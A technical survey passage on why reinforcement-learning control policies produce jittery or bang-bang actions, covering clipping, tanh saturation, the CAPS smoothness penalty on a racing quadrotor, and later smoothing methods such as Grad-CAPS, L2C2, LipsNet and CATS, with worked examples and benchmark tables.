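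If the minimum-time cart starts at rest one unit from the mark and applies full thrust in the wrong direction for one step of 0.05 seconds, it arrives about 0.1 seconds late. With a step of 0.005 seconds, one wrong action delays it by about 0.01 seconds. A critic whose estimates are wrong by up to 0.02 seconds ranks the two thrust limits correctly with the longer step but may reverse them with the shorter one.

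In Tallec and colleagues' experiments, two standard methods that rely on such a critic performed badly with short time steps. A version that learned A separately, so that the differences between actions did not shrink, performed well over a much wider range of step lengths. But they compared returns, and a policy can lose return without jittering. A better way to test this explanation would be to train the same agent on the same task at several control rates and measure its jitter. If jitter did not rise with the control rate, the high control rate would not be the cause.

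The controller's speed can't explain the switching in the tracking task either. The system there responds completely within one step, so the controller is no faster than the system it controls.

### Clipped samples

Clipping Gaussian samples to the allowed range can by itself make a policy look bang-bang. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2 and limits of -1 and 1, about 31% of samples land on each limit, although the average action is zero. Fujita and Maeda (2018) point out in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* that the distribution of executed actions can then have several peaks, even though the Gaussian has only one.

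Researchers disagree about whether clipping also pushes the policy towards the limits during training. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning*, a 2025 paper on a legged robot that rides a skateboard, argues that it does. In this account, the update combines the probability of the original sample with the value of the clipped action, and this mismatch favours actions outside the range. A wider distribution then produces more such samples, which widen the distribution further.

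Fujita and Maeda prove that the usual update is correct on average. The environment responds only to the clipped action, so a sample of 1.7 has the same value as a sample of 1. The usual update is noisier than it needs to be, though, and they derive a less noisy one that generally did better in their experiments. Their proof assumes that the program uses the probability of the sample as drawn. Using the probability of the clipped action instead would bias the update.

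An unbiased update can still leave a policy stuck. If a Gaussian policy's mean drifts to 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 3 samples in 100,000 fall below the upper limit of 1. The agent executes the limit almost every time, so it collects almost no evidence that a moderate action would be better. *SOMA* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to stack objects, gives a similar reason for avoiding Gaussians: clipping concentrates probability at the limits, which weakens the update there and stalls learning. It uses a Beta distribution instead, which produces only values within a fixed range.

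Clipping doesn't explain most of the jitter that remains after training. Mysore and colleagues found that on the lunar lander, TD3 policies, which output a single action, were less smooth than PPO policies, which sample from a distribution. TD3 scored 37.9 and PPO 11.4, where lower is smoother and the scale differs from the one above. They suggest that randomness helps by improving exploration. SAC also samples, and it tends to be smoother than TD3. *POISE* gives a different explanation for this, which is that SAC trains its policy towards a spread of good actions, whose average changes gradually even where the single best action jumps.

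### The shrinking gradient of tanh

Policies that use tanh instead of clipping have a related problem, because the action responds less to the network's output near the limits. If u is the output before tanh and a = tanh(u) is the action, a small change in u changes a by 1 − a² times as much. This factor is 1 at a = 0, 0.19 at a = 0.9 and 0.02 at a = 0.99.

In SAC, the critic's slope passes back through tanh, so the same factor also multiplies the update to u. With plain gradient steps, u changes 50 times more slowly at a = 0.99 than at a = 0, and each change in u moves the action 50 times less, so the action moves about 2,500 times more slowly. Common optimizers rescale the gradients, which can offset part of this slowdown.

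The slowdown could keep a policy that saturated early in training at the limit after the critic has learned that a moderate action is better. It could also make a policy stop short of a limit when the limit is best. Shamass tested the second possibility in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (September 2026) by adding a term to SAC's update that passes the critic's slope directly to u, without the factor 1 − a². At a = 0.99, the added term is about 50 times as strong as the ordinary one.

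The main experiment used the minimum-time cart, whose best action is always at a limit. The cart could change its thrust every 0.05 seconds and had up to 200 steps to bring both its position and velocity within 0.1 of zero. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a correct switching rule averaged a total reward of −30.3. Shamass trained ten pairs of agents for 40,000 steps, with and without the added term, and tested them from the same 44 starting states. One version applied the term everywhere, and another applied it only when the policy's mean action was between 0.9 and 0.999 in size.

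| Training method | Average return | Trips that reached the target | Steps with action size of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −31.6 | 100% | 32% |
| Added term everywhere | −195.5 | 2% | 99% |
| Added term near the limits only | −108.6 | 58% | 5% |

Ordinary SAC came within about 4% of the reference rule, so the shrinking gradient had not prevented it from learning the task. Its return matched that of a controller restricted to 90% of full thrust. When the added term applied to all actions, the agent saturated almost all the time but failed to reverse when it should have. The term keeps pushing the action towards whichever limit the critic favours, even when the action is almost there, which makes the policy harder to switch. Restricting the term to actions near the limits prevented the constant saturation, but the agents still did much worse than ordinary SAC.

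Shamass also used the restricted version to continue training a MetaDrive policy that had succeeded on about 92% of its trips in light traffic. In heavier traffic, with SAC's usual bonus for randomness, the return was 155 with the added term and 162 without it. With the term, collisions fell from 39% to 31% of trips, but departures from the road rose from 10% to 17%. The term raised the return only when Shamass removed the bonus. The return then rose from 138 to 151, still below ordinary SAC's 162. Most of these comparisons used one pair of training runs, and the policies generally became worse than the one they started from, so the cart results are stronger evidence.

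The experiments are evidence against the idea that tanh prevents policies from reaching action limits when doing so is useful, but they do not test whether tanh traps a policy at a limit when a moderate action is best. An experimenter could test that by starting the tracking task with a saturated policy and comparing how quickly it recovers with and without the shrinkage.

### Telling optimal extremes from failed training

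The share of saturated actions is a poor guide to whether a policy is optimal, so a diagnosis has to start from the task. On Shamass's cart, the policy at or near a limit on 32% of steps was almost optimal, while the one at or near a limit on 99% of steps nearly always failed.

Theory generally predicts extreme actions if the action enters the dynamics and the reward linearly, and moderate ones if the reward includes a curved penalty on the action. For some systems, the theory also limits the number of switches between extremes. A long time step can make a moderate action best even where the continuous-time theory predicts an extreme one.

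The next step is to run the policy in simulation with exact observations, using its mean action instead of random samples. If the extreme actions disappear, they came from clipped samples or sensor noise. If they remain, the policy itself produces them, possibly because its mean drifted far outside the allowed range during training.

Capping the action then shows whether the extremes are useful. The table compares the cart task, where full force is optimal, with the tracking task, where the policy uses only two action values.

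| Check | Minimum-time cart | Two-valued policy in the tracking task |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in theory | At a limit until arrival | Equal to the error |
| Reversals | At most one | One at every step |
| Effect of capping actions at half the limit | Fastest one-unit trip takes 41% longer | Average error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 |

The cart takes longer under the cap because it needs the extra force, while the tracking policy improves because smaller actions overshoot less. For a fair comparison, the agent should be retrained under the cap. A cart policy that learned to brake at the last moment would overshoot badly with half the braking force, so testing it without retraining would exaggerate the value of full force.

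The critic can provide a quicker but inconclusive check. *POISE* derives a formula for the estimated return that an agent loses by keeping its previous best action for one more step. If this loss is small, switching has little benefit according to the critic's estimates. But those estimates may be the source of the problem, and the formula covers only one step. A policy can depend on rapid corrections even if each one makes little difference. When agents in the same study had to hold each action for four steps, the policies trained by the comparison methods lost 81% to 100% of their return on the hopper and walker tasks.

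Sometimes an agent's score hardly changes when it trains with a cap or small penalty on its actions. Seyde and colleagues' walker, for example, learned a gentler gait that scored almost as well under the original reward. In such cases, the extreme actions are unnecessary, but they don't show that training failed to maximize the reward. Full and moderate force earn nearly the same reward, so a better critic or longer training may not make the actions gentler. The designer has to penalize wear, heat or discomfort, or constrain the policy directly.

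## A quadrotor trained with a smoothness penalty

Mysore and colleagues were working with a racing quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, whose neural network controller followed the pilot's commands well but overheated the motors. To address this, they developed the penalty that reduced switching in the tracking task. The penalty, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), applies to the policy itself, and they measured its effect in flight.

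### Accurate flight with overheating motors

The overheating controller was Neuroflight, which Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) introduced as the first open-source flight firmware built around a neural network. The pilot sets how fast the aircraft should rotate about each of its three axes, and the network sets the power of the four motors to match. Most drones instead use a *PID controller*, which adds three terms proportional to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Koch and colleagues trained their network with PPO in a simulator and then loaded it onto the drone.

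Koch and colleagues knew that rapidly changing commands could destroy the motors. Each change of speed draws extra current through the motor's windings, and the heat can melt the insulation and short out the motor. With a reward based only on the rotation error, the network constantly corrected itself and produced such commands. They therefore added a reward for small changes in motor power, which applied only when the rotation error was small, so that it wouldn't slow the response to a new command. The revised training reduced the changes in motor power by 88% in simulation. Other versions of the reward had side effects. For instance, penalizing the number of oscillations but not their size could produce a slow square wave, which is a bang-bang signal with fewer switches.

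In *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch (2019) then built a more accurate simulation of the drone and trained a new network. In simulation, the network's motor commands changed half as much per step as a PID controller's. In seven real flights, the average rotation error was about 5 degrees per second, and the pilot reported precise, smooth handling. But the motors produced "immense heat" and had to cool between flights. Koch also tried dozens of other policies, but they oscillated so severely that he abandoned their test flights.

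The pilot's report and the hot motors are compatible because the motors had to carry out rapid changes that the drone's body then filtered out, as the simulated robots' bodies did. The strongest oscillation in the motor commands had a frequency of about 330 hertz, according to *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020).

### The temporal and spatial terms

CAPS changes the quantity that the policy maximizes during training. If J is the algorithm's usual objective, such as the critic's estimate for the policy's actions, the new objective is

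J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S,

with

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ and L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖.

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and the double bars denote the Euclidean distance between two actions. The temporal term L_T compares the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term L_S compares the action in the current state with the action in a random nearby state s̄_t. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each term. Mysore and colleagues chose them separately for each algorithm and task.

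The table below applies the temporal term to five signals of six actions each, with limits of −1 and 1.

| Action signal | Sum of L_T over five changes | Average per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The penalty for the alternating signal in the first row is ten times the penalty for the gentle one in the second. The last three rows have the same penalty, although one is a single full reversal, one is a steady decline and one is jitter. For a single action, the sum of L_T is the signal's total variation, which doesn't depend on whether a change happens in one jump or in many small steps. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and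 colleagues, 2024) criticizes CAPS for not distinguishing a zigzag from a steady change. The temporal penalty is also small for the minimum-time cart, whose one reversal adds 2 however long the trip takes.

The spatial term is aimed at sensor noise and differences between the simulator and the real machine. Training draws the nearby state from a normal distribution around the current one, with a standard deviation σ based on the expected measurement noise. If the policy has a slope of k, the average penalty is about 0.8kσ, so steeper policies, which amplify noise more, have larger penalties. A bang-bang rule incurs this penalty only near its switching curve. On the curve, half of the nearby states have the opposite action, so the average penalty is 1. Three standard deviations away, it is about 0.003.

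Neither term penalizes large actions, as long as they stay constant.

To compare controllers, Mysore and colleagues also defined the smoothness score

Sm = (2/(n f_s)) × (M₁f₁ + … + M_n f_n).

This breaks the action signal into n frequencies, where M_i is the amplitude at frequency f_i and f_s is the number of samples per second. The score weights each amplitude by its frequency, so an oscillation of size 0.1 at 300 hertz adds as much as one of size 1 at 30 hertz. A constant action adds nothing. Engineers often look instead for the largest high-frequency peak, but the neural controllers' signals didn't always have a distinct peak. Scores are useful for comparing controllers on the same task but aren't necessarily comparable across tasks.

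### Penalizing the loss instead of the reward

Neuroflight had already penalized jitter on this drone through a reward that favoured small changes in motor power. CAPS instead adds its penalty to the policy's *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes, which here is −J_CAPS. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) calls such methods loss regularization and notes that they leave the reward unchanged.

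A penalty in the reward affects the policy only indirectly. The agent has to experience the penalty, the critic has to learn how it changes the return, and the policy is then trained on the critic's estimates, whose errors can hide the small penalty for jitter. A penalty in the loss doesn't rely on those estimates, because the program can calculate exactly how each of the policy network's parameters affects L_T and L_S.

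The penalty in the loss therefore has the most influence where the critic is flat. Suppose that a\* is the action with the highest estimate, and that the estimate falls by (μ/2)(a − a\*)² for any other action a. If the previous action is a′ and stays fixed, the policy maximizes

−(μ/2)(a − a\*)² − λ|a − a′|.

The best action is a′ if a′ is within λ/μ of a\*. Otherwise, it lies between the two, at a distance of λ/μ from a\*. With λ = 0.1 and a sharply curved critic (μ = 2), the penalty moves the action by at most 0.05. With a flatter critic (μ = 0.1), it can move the action by as much as 1, which is half the action range. The same weight can therefore remove jitter that has little effect on the return while leaving important actions almost unchanged.

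A reward penalty also has an advantage. It counts towards the return, so the agent can learn to make one large change now to avoid several later. L_T, by contrast, compares only consecutive actions, and training treats the next state as given. But an action-change penalty in the reward works properly only if the policy observes its previous action, and Neuroflight's network received only the rotation errors and how they had changed. CAPS needs no extra input because it compares the policy's outputs directly.

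An agent can still learn to do nothing useful when the penalty is moved to the loss. Any policy that takes the same action in every state has a CAPS penalty of zero. If rewards are so rare that the critic provides no learning signal, the penalty would still push the policy towards constant behaviour.

### Results in flight

Mysore and colleagues used the same learning algorithm, network design and drone as Neuroflight but removed most of Neuroflight's reward. In simulation, with a reward only for accurate tracking, agents trained with CAPS tracked about as well as agents trained without it and kept their motor use below 20%. For the real flights, Mysore and colleagues added a reward for keeping a minimum thrust of about 30%, which the drone needed to stay in the air. Training took at most 1 million steps, a tenth as many as Neuroflight.

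The table compares the controllers in flight. Tracking error is the average difference between the commanded and actual rotation rates. The smoothness scores are multiplied by 1,000 and also include simulation results. The last three rows are averages over ten independently trained agents, while the Neuroflight row is for the single best agent from the earlier project.

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current in flight (amperes) | Smoothness score in simulation | Smoothness score in flight |
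|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

With CAPS, the drone used 79% less current than with Neuroflight and 40% less than with the PID controller. Its smoothness score was 96% lower than Neuroflight's (lower is smoother). But its tracking error was 79% larger than Neuroflight's and 85% larger than the PID controller's. Mysore and colleagues considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, whereas only a few Neuroflight agents had been.

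The comparison of currents is approximate. According to *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Neuroflight's 22.87 amperes came from a hover test, and its tests had to be limited because the motors overheated. The smoothness scores complicate the explanation that Neuroflight was smooth in simulation and became jittery on the real drone. Its score in simulation was already 11 times the PID controller's, and it rose by only a third on the real drone, from 3.23 to 4.3. Koch had found smaller changes than a PID controller's in his own simulation, but he used a different measure and different commands.

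With the temporal term alone, the score was low in simulation but 20 times higher in flight, which suggests that the policy still amplified differences between the simulator and the real drone. With the spatial term alone, the drone used the least current but tracked worst, and its motor commands tended to jump between a few distinct levels. Using both terms gave the smoothest commands and almost the same tracking error in simulation and in flight. Agents trained with only the temporal term tracked somewhat better in flight, but the difference was smaller than the spread between agents.

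#### A better reward on the same drone

The same research group also trained this drone to fly smoothly by redesigning the reward. *How to Train your Quadrotor* attributes Neuroflight's problems partly to summing reward terms with coefficients ranging from 100 to a billion. In a sum, a good result on one term can make up for a bad one on another. The new reward scores tracking, thrust and smoothness from 0 to 1 and takes the geometric mean of the scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so the agent gains less by neglecting smoothness.

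The network also received its previous motor commands as an input. The commands it was trained to follow varied continuously, like a pilot's, instead of jumping to a value and staying there. The agents drew 5.86 amperes on average and had a tracking error of 4.20 degrees per second. They used slightly more current than the CAPS agents but had less than half the tracking error.

The drone could therefore draw low current without CAPS's loss of accuracy, and a smoothness penalty in the reward could work on it. But the two projects differed in more than where they put the penalty, so their results don't show which placement is better. A fairer test would use the redesigned reward and training commands to train agents with and without CAPS. The main practical advantage of CAPS is that it produced usable controllers with a much simpler reward, though its own weights still needed tuning.

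### Benchmark tasks

Mysore and colleagues also tested CAPS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, reaching a target with a robot arm and making a four-legged ant run. They used SAC, TD3, PPO and DDPG, an older algorithm that TD3 builds on. For each combination of task and algorithm, they trained 11 agents with CAPS and 11 without it. The table shows how much CAPS reduced the average smoothness score and whether it raised or lowered the average return.

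| Algorithm | Pendulum | Lunar lander | Robot arm | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 85%, return fell | 52%, return fell | 19%, return fell | 52%, return rose |
| SAC | 47%, return fell | 6%, return rose | 17%, return fell | 6%, return rose |
| TD3 | 87%, return fell | 56%, return fell | 19%, return rose | 13%, return rose |
| PPO | 13%, return rose | 12%, return fell | 25%, return fell | 74%, return rose |

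The average score improved in all 16 comparisons, while the return fell in nine. The return fell most clearly on the pendulum, from −146 to −188 for DDPG, −140 to −166 for SAC and −153 to −173 for TD3. Each of these drops was larger than the spread between agents. Mysore and colleagues explain that the smoother agents took longer to reach their goals. On the lunar lander and robot arm, agents trained in the same way varied too much to tell whether the smaller falls were real. All four average returns rose on the ant, but these gains are uncertain for the same reason.

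The amount of smoothing depended on both the algorithm and the task. Without CAPS, DDPG and TD3 were by far the least smooth on the pendulum, and they improved most there. PPO was already much smoother there and improved by only 13%. But it improved by 74% on the ant, so the idea that the ant's dynamics leave little room for smoothing fits SAC and TD3 better than it fits PPO.

### Why not filter the commands?

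A filter between the network and the motors can smooth the commands without new training, but it adds a delay that was absent when the policy was trained. An *exponential moving average*, for example, mixes each new command with the filter's previous output, so the result changes more slowly than the commands but also lags behind them.

The tracking task, where the ideal action equals the error, shows the problem. Suppose a filter executes half the new command plus half its previous output. An initial error of 0.6 falls to 0.3 and then to 0. The policy's next command is 0, but the filter still executes 0.15, half its last output, so the system overshoots by 0.15 before it gradually settles.

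The same policy, which is ideal without the filter, can become unstable when the delay is longer. If the filter executes the average of the last four commands, the system overshoots but eventually settles. With five, each swing is a few percent larger than the one before, until the action limits cap the oscillation.

Mysore and colleagues tested three filters on a well-trained network in this task, with a fixed goal. They first tuned the filters to work well with a PID controller. An exponential moving average and a median filter, which outputs the middle value of recent commands, caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which outputs a weighted average of a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control.

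If an agent trains with the filter in place, the next state depends on the filter's earlier outputs as well as on the current state and command. In early tests, agents that couldn't observe this history failed to learn. Agents that could observe it learned some simple tasks, but Mysore and colleagues couldn't make the approach work on the drone. An agent that observes the history can also undo the filter's smoothing. With the half-and-half filter and an error of 0.4, the policy can request 0.8 and then −0.4. The filter outputs 0.4 and then 0, as if it weren't there. Training with a filter therefore doesn't guarantee smooth actions unless something else discourages the agent from compensating for it.

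These experiments don't show that filters are generally unsuitable for learned controllers, because the published filter test used one simple task and filters tuned for a different controller. A filter that removes only frequencies far above those the policy needs adds little delay. Koch mentions that Bagnell and Schneider put a low-pass filter on the outputs of a learned helicopter controller in 2001. *Improving Action Smoothness for a Cascaded Online Learning Flight Control System* (2025) combines a low-pass filter with a temporal smoothness method in a flight controller that continues to learn online. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues build a filter into the policy network, so the network trains with the filter it will use.

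## Later smoothing methods compared

CAPS, the penalty used on the racing quadrotor, limits the difference between consecutive actions and between actions in nearby states. A strong penalty can also suppress changes that the task requires. Later methods are designed to remove the jitter without suppressing those changes, and they differ mainly in what they constrain.

### Penalizing zigzags

Lee, Cao and colleagues, who criticized CAPS for treating a zigzag and a steady change alike, proposed Grad-CAPS as an alternative. It compares each change in the action with the next change. For a single action, the penalty is

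|(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})| × tanh(1/|a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}|).

The first factor is zero if the action keeps changing by the same amount. The second is close to 1 if the action returns to where it was two steps earlier, as in a zigzag, and smaller if it ends up somewhere else. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

The table shows the total penalty for four signals. For comparison, it also gives the total change, which CAPS penalizes, and the total squared change, which some later methods use.

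| Action signal | Total change | Total squared change | Grad-CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 4 | 1.85 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAPS penalizes the zigzag most and doesn't penalize the steady decline. Squaring the changes gives one large jump a larger penalty than the same total change made in small steps, but it doesn't distinguish the zigzag from the decline.

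Lee, Cao and colleagues tested both penalties with SAC. On a simulated cheetah, CAPS reduced the average change per step by 39% but also reduced the return by 22%. Grad-CAPS kept the return but reduced the average change by only 10%. On a humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the change by 34% and raised the return by 6%. Measuring the average change per step favours CAPS, because CAPS minimizes that same quantity.

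### Choosing which states should receive similar actions

CAPS's spatial term compares the current state with random states drawn at a fixed scale, which the designer has to choose for each task. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, takes the scale from the system's own movement. If the state moves from s to s′, the comparison state is

s̃ = s + u(s′ − s),

with a separate random u between −1 and 1 for each state variable. The closer s̃ is to s, the more weight the difference between their actions receives. For the cart with steps of 0.05 seconds, the comparison positions lie within about 0.05 units when the cart's speed is 1, and within about 0.005 when its speed is 0.1.

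In Kobayashi's four simulated tasks, CAPS made the policies almost constant. On the ant, the average action change fell from 0.635 to 0.002 and the return from 2,724 to 911. L2C2 preserved the ant's return but reduced the average change only to 0.531. Kobayashi used the CAPS settings from its published code and acknowledges that tuning them might have prevented the near-constant policies.

Even L2C2's comparison states are artificial, because the system may never visit them. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, use only states that occurred. Their method, ASAP, treats the states that can follow the same previous state as similar. A second output of the policy network, π_P, learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty is

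L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖².

Suppose a random disturbance leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the policy's actions there are 0.4 and 0.6. The best prediction is 0.5, so the penalty pulls both actions towards 0.5. The penalty is the same whether the previous action was 0.5 or −0.5, so a predictable reversal would incur almost no penalty. ASAP adds the Grad-CAPS idea as a separate temporal term.

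With PPO, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% across six tasks. Most of the smoothing on the two-legged walker came from the temporal term, which on its own reduced the score from 1.76 to 0.54. Adding the new spatial term reduced it further, to 0.35, and raised the return from 2,659 to 3,128. On the hopper, the spatial term also reduced the score, but the return fell from 2,963 to 2,691.

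### Limiting the policy's sensitivity

Another group of methods limits the slope of the policy in every direction. A policy is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a number K, its Lipschitz constant, such that

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ K‖s₁ − s₂‖

for any two states. A small K prevents small changes in the state, including sensor noise, from causing large changes in the action.

In *LipsNet* (2023), Song, Duan and colleagues build this limit into the policy network. The network divides its ordinary output f(s) by the size of its Jacobian and multiplies the result by a learned limit K(s). If the slope is 20 and K(s) is 2, the output shrinks to a tenth and the slope becomes 2. The controller must calculate the Jacobian each time it acts, which can be too slow for a robot's onboard computer. In LipsNet's successor, LipsNet++, Song, Chen and colleagues instead penalize the Jacobian during training and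 add a built-in filter.

Lipschitz-Constrained Policies (LCP) works with an ordinary network. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, maximize

J(π) − λE‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖²,

where the gradient measures how strongly the probability of an action depends on the state. For a single state variable and a Gaussian policy whose mean has slope k and whose standard deviation is a constant σ, the expected penalty is k²/σ². Doubling the slope quadruples the penalty. Doubling the randomness cuts it to a quarter, however, so the policy can also reduce the penalty without smoothing its average action.

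Chen and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk and measured jitter as the third derivative of the action. LCP reduced jitter from 42.2 to 3.2, but the return for following commands also fell, from 28.9 to 26.0. Conventional smoothness rewards gave a jitter of 5.7 and a return of 26.6. The returns of the two smoothing methods are too close to separate, and LCP has the clearer advantage of replacing several reward terms with one weight. The LCP policies also worked on real humanoid robots, and *DAMP* (2026) still uses the LCP penalty for humanoid walking.

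A single limit applies equally in all directions, but a robot may need to respond firmly in one direction and yield in another. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) therefore derives a direction-dependent limit from the maximum stiffness the designer wants. In the paper's experiments, this limit made walking more stable and reduced oscillations and energy use.

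### CATS: a temporal penalty that grows during training

Ahn and colleagues simplified the approach in October 2026. Their method, CATS, keeps only the temporal penalty and increases its weight during training. If μ(s) is the policy's average action in state s, the penalty is

L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²,

and its weight after k of K training steps is λk/K.

Researchers had generally paired a temporal penalty with a spatial one because noise can push the observation off the system's path. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal penalty also has a spatial effect.

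Several states may lead to the same next state s′. The penalty pulls the action in each of them towards the action in s′, and so pulls these actions towards each other. To make this precise, draw two states u and v independently from the states that precede s′, and let m be the average action over those preceding states. The temporal penalty for s′ then splits into the variance of the preceding actions and the squared distance from their average to the next action:

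E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(u) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖².

The expected squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so

E‖μ(u) − μ(v)‖² = 2E‖μ(u) − m‖² ≤ 2E‖μ(u) − μ(s′)‖².

Let L_S be the average of the left side over all next states. Averaging both sides gives L_S ≤ 2L_T, so a small temporal penalty guarantees similar actions in states that share a next state.

For example, suppose two equally likely states have actions of 0.3 and 0.7, and both lead to a state with an action of 0.4. The temporal penalty is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05. Two independent draws give the same state half the time, and otherwise their actions differ by 0.4. The expected squared difference between their actions is therefore 0.08, below the bound of 0.10.

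The proof doesn't establish that nearby states share next states. If each state had only one possible predecessor, u and v would always be the same state and the bound would hold trivially for any policy. Ahn and colleagues therefore tested the effect directly by comparing the actions that preceded nearly identical next states in separate episodes. For PPO on the hopper, CATS reduced the average squared difference from 0.384 to 0.006. CATS policies were also about as insensitive to observation noise as those from several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except with SAC on the lunar lander.

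#### Benchmark results

The table shows average results over ten training runs without observation noise. Lower smoothness scores are better. The fourth column gives the highest return among CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and LipsNet++.

| Task and algorithm | Return, no smoothing | Return, CATS | Highest return, other methods | Score, no smoothing | Score, CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1411 | 2973 | 2807 (ASAP) | 1.464 | 0.127 |
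| Hopper, PPO | 2658 | 3002 | 3309 (Grad-CAPS) | 1.162 | 0.222 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 221 | 227 | 218 (Grad-CAPS) | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −218 | −184 | −175 (CAPS) | 0.469 | 0.343 |
| Walker, PPO | 3510 | 4071 | 3754 (ASAP) | 1.682 | 0.407 |
| Ant, SAC | 3656 | 4251 | 4283 (LipsNet++) | 2.286 | 0.557 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2656 | 3046 | 3014 (ASAP) | 1.507 | 0.259 |
| Lunar lander, SAC | 275.9 | 278.2 | 275.7 (ASAP) | 0.424 | 0.196 |
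| Pendulum, SAC | −149.3 | −149.0 | −148.1 (ASAP) | 0.984 | 0.291 |
| Walker, SAC | 4189 | 4714 | 4651 (CAPS) | 1.268 | 0.419 |

CATS had the best smoothness score in nine of the ten comparisons and the highest return in six. On the ant with SAC, LipsNet++ had a slightly higher return than CATS, but its smoothness score of 2.264 was almost the same as without smoothing. On the hopper with PPO, Grad-CAPS had a return about 10% higher than CATS, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On the ant with PPO, CATS greatly increased the return, but every other method except L2C2 also increased it.

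The comparison favours CATS in one respect, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these tests but took the settings for the other four methods from the ASAP study. For the two methods they tuned, they chose the smoothest setting that didn't clearly reduce the return. A fairer test on the hopper and walker compared CAPS's temporal and spatial terms, each used separately, at similar smoothness scores. Returns were similar with moderate smoothing, but the temporal term preserved much more of the return when smoothing was strong.

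Increasing the penalty weight gradually also helped. On the ant with SAC, CATS achieved a return of 4,251, compared with 2,572 when the full weight was applied from the start and 3,129 when half the weight was applied throughout. A strong early penalty can stop a policy from finding a good gait, but a policy that learns to walk first can then become smoother.

An explicit spatial term may still help when sensors are very noisy. When Ahn and colleagues added noise of up to 50%, as they had in their tests of ordinary agents, CAPS was smoother than CATS on the walker with PPO, with a smoothness score of 0.96 against 1.12, and the two methods had almost equal returns.

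#### A robot arm

Ahn and colleagues also trained PPO policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka robot arm. In one task, the arm had to hold its tip near each of 36 targets for a second. In the other, it had to place a cube near each of 10 targets.

| Successful trials on the robot | PPO | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, within 5 cm | 1 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Reach, within 10 cm | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
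| Place cube | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The ordinary PPO policy oscillated too much to stay near the reaching target. CAPS and CATS both helped, but they succeeded less often on the robot than in simulation, where they had succeeded on nearly every 5 cm trial, so jitter was only part of the difference between the simulator and the robot. The placing results are too close to rank the methods.

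### Three faults in L2C2

L2C2 produced little smoothing in the CATS benchmark and sometimes increased jitter. In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, submitted in June, Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026) argue that three problems with L2C2's implementation are to blame, not the idea of a local neighbourhood.

1. L2C2 measures the distance to a comparison state by the largest of its random multipliers, ignoring sign. With two state variables, this averages 0.67. With 100, it averages 0.99, so almost every comparison state counts as distant and receives the lowest weight. The new version raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of variables.

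2. L2C2 measures the difference between two action distributions by their Hellinger distance, which can't exceed 1. For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1, bringing their means from 1 apart to 0.5 apart lowers the squared distance only from 1.00 to 0.96. Training therefore has little incentive to fix the largest differences. The new version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit and falls from 50 to 12.5 in the same case.

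3. L2C2 averages the penalty over a batch of states, although a Lipschitz constant depends on the worst case. The new version gives larger penalties more weight. If four states have penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 5, the last now receives 93% of the weight instead of 25%.

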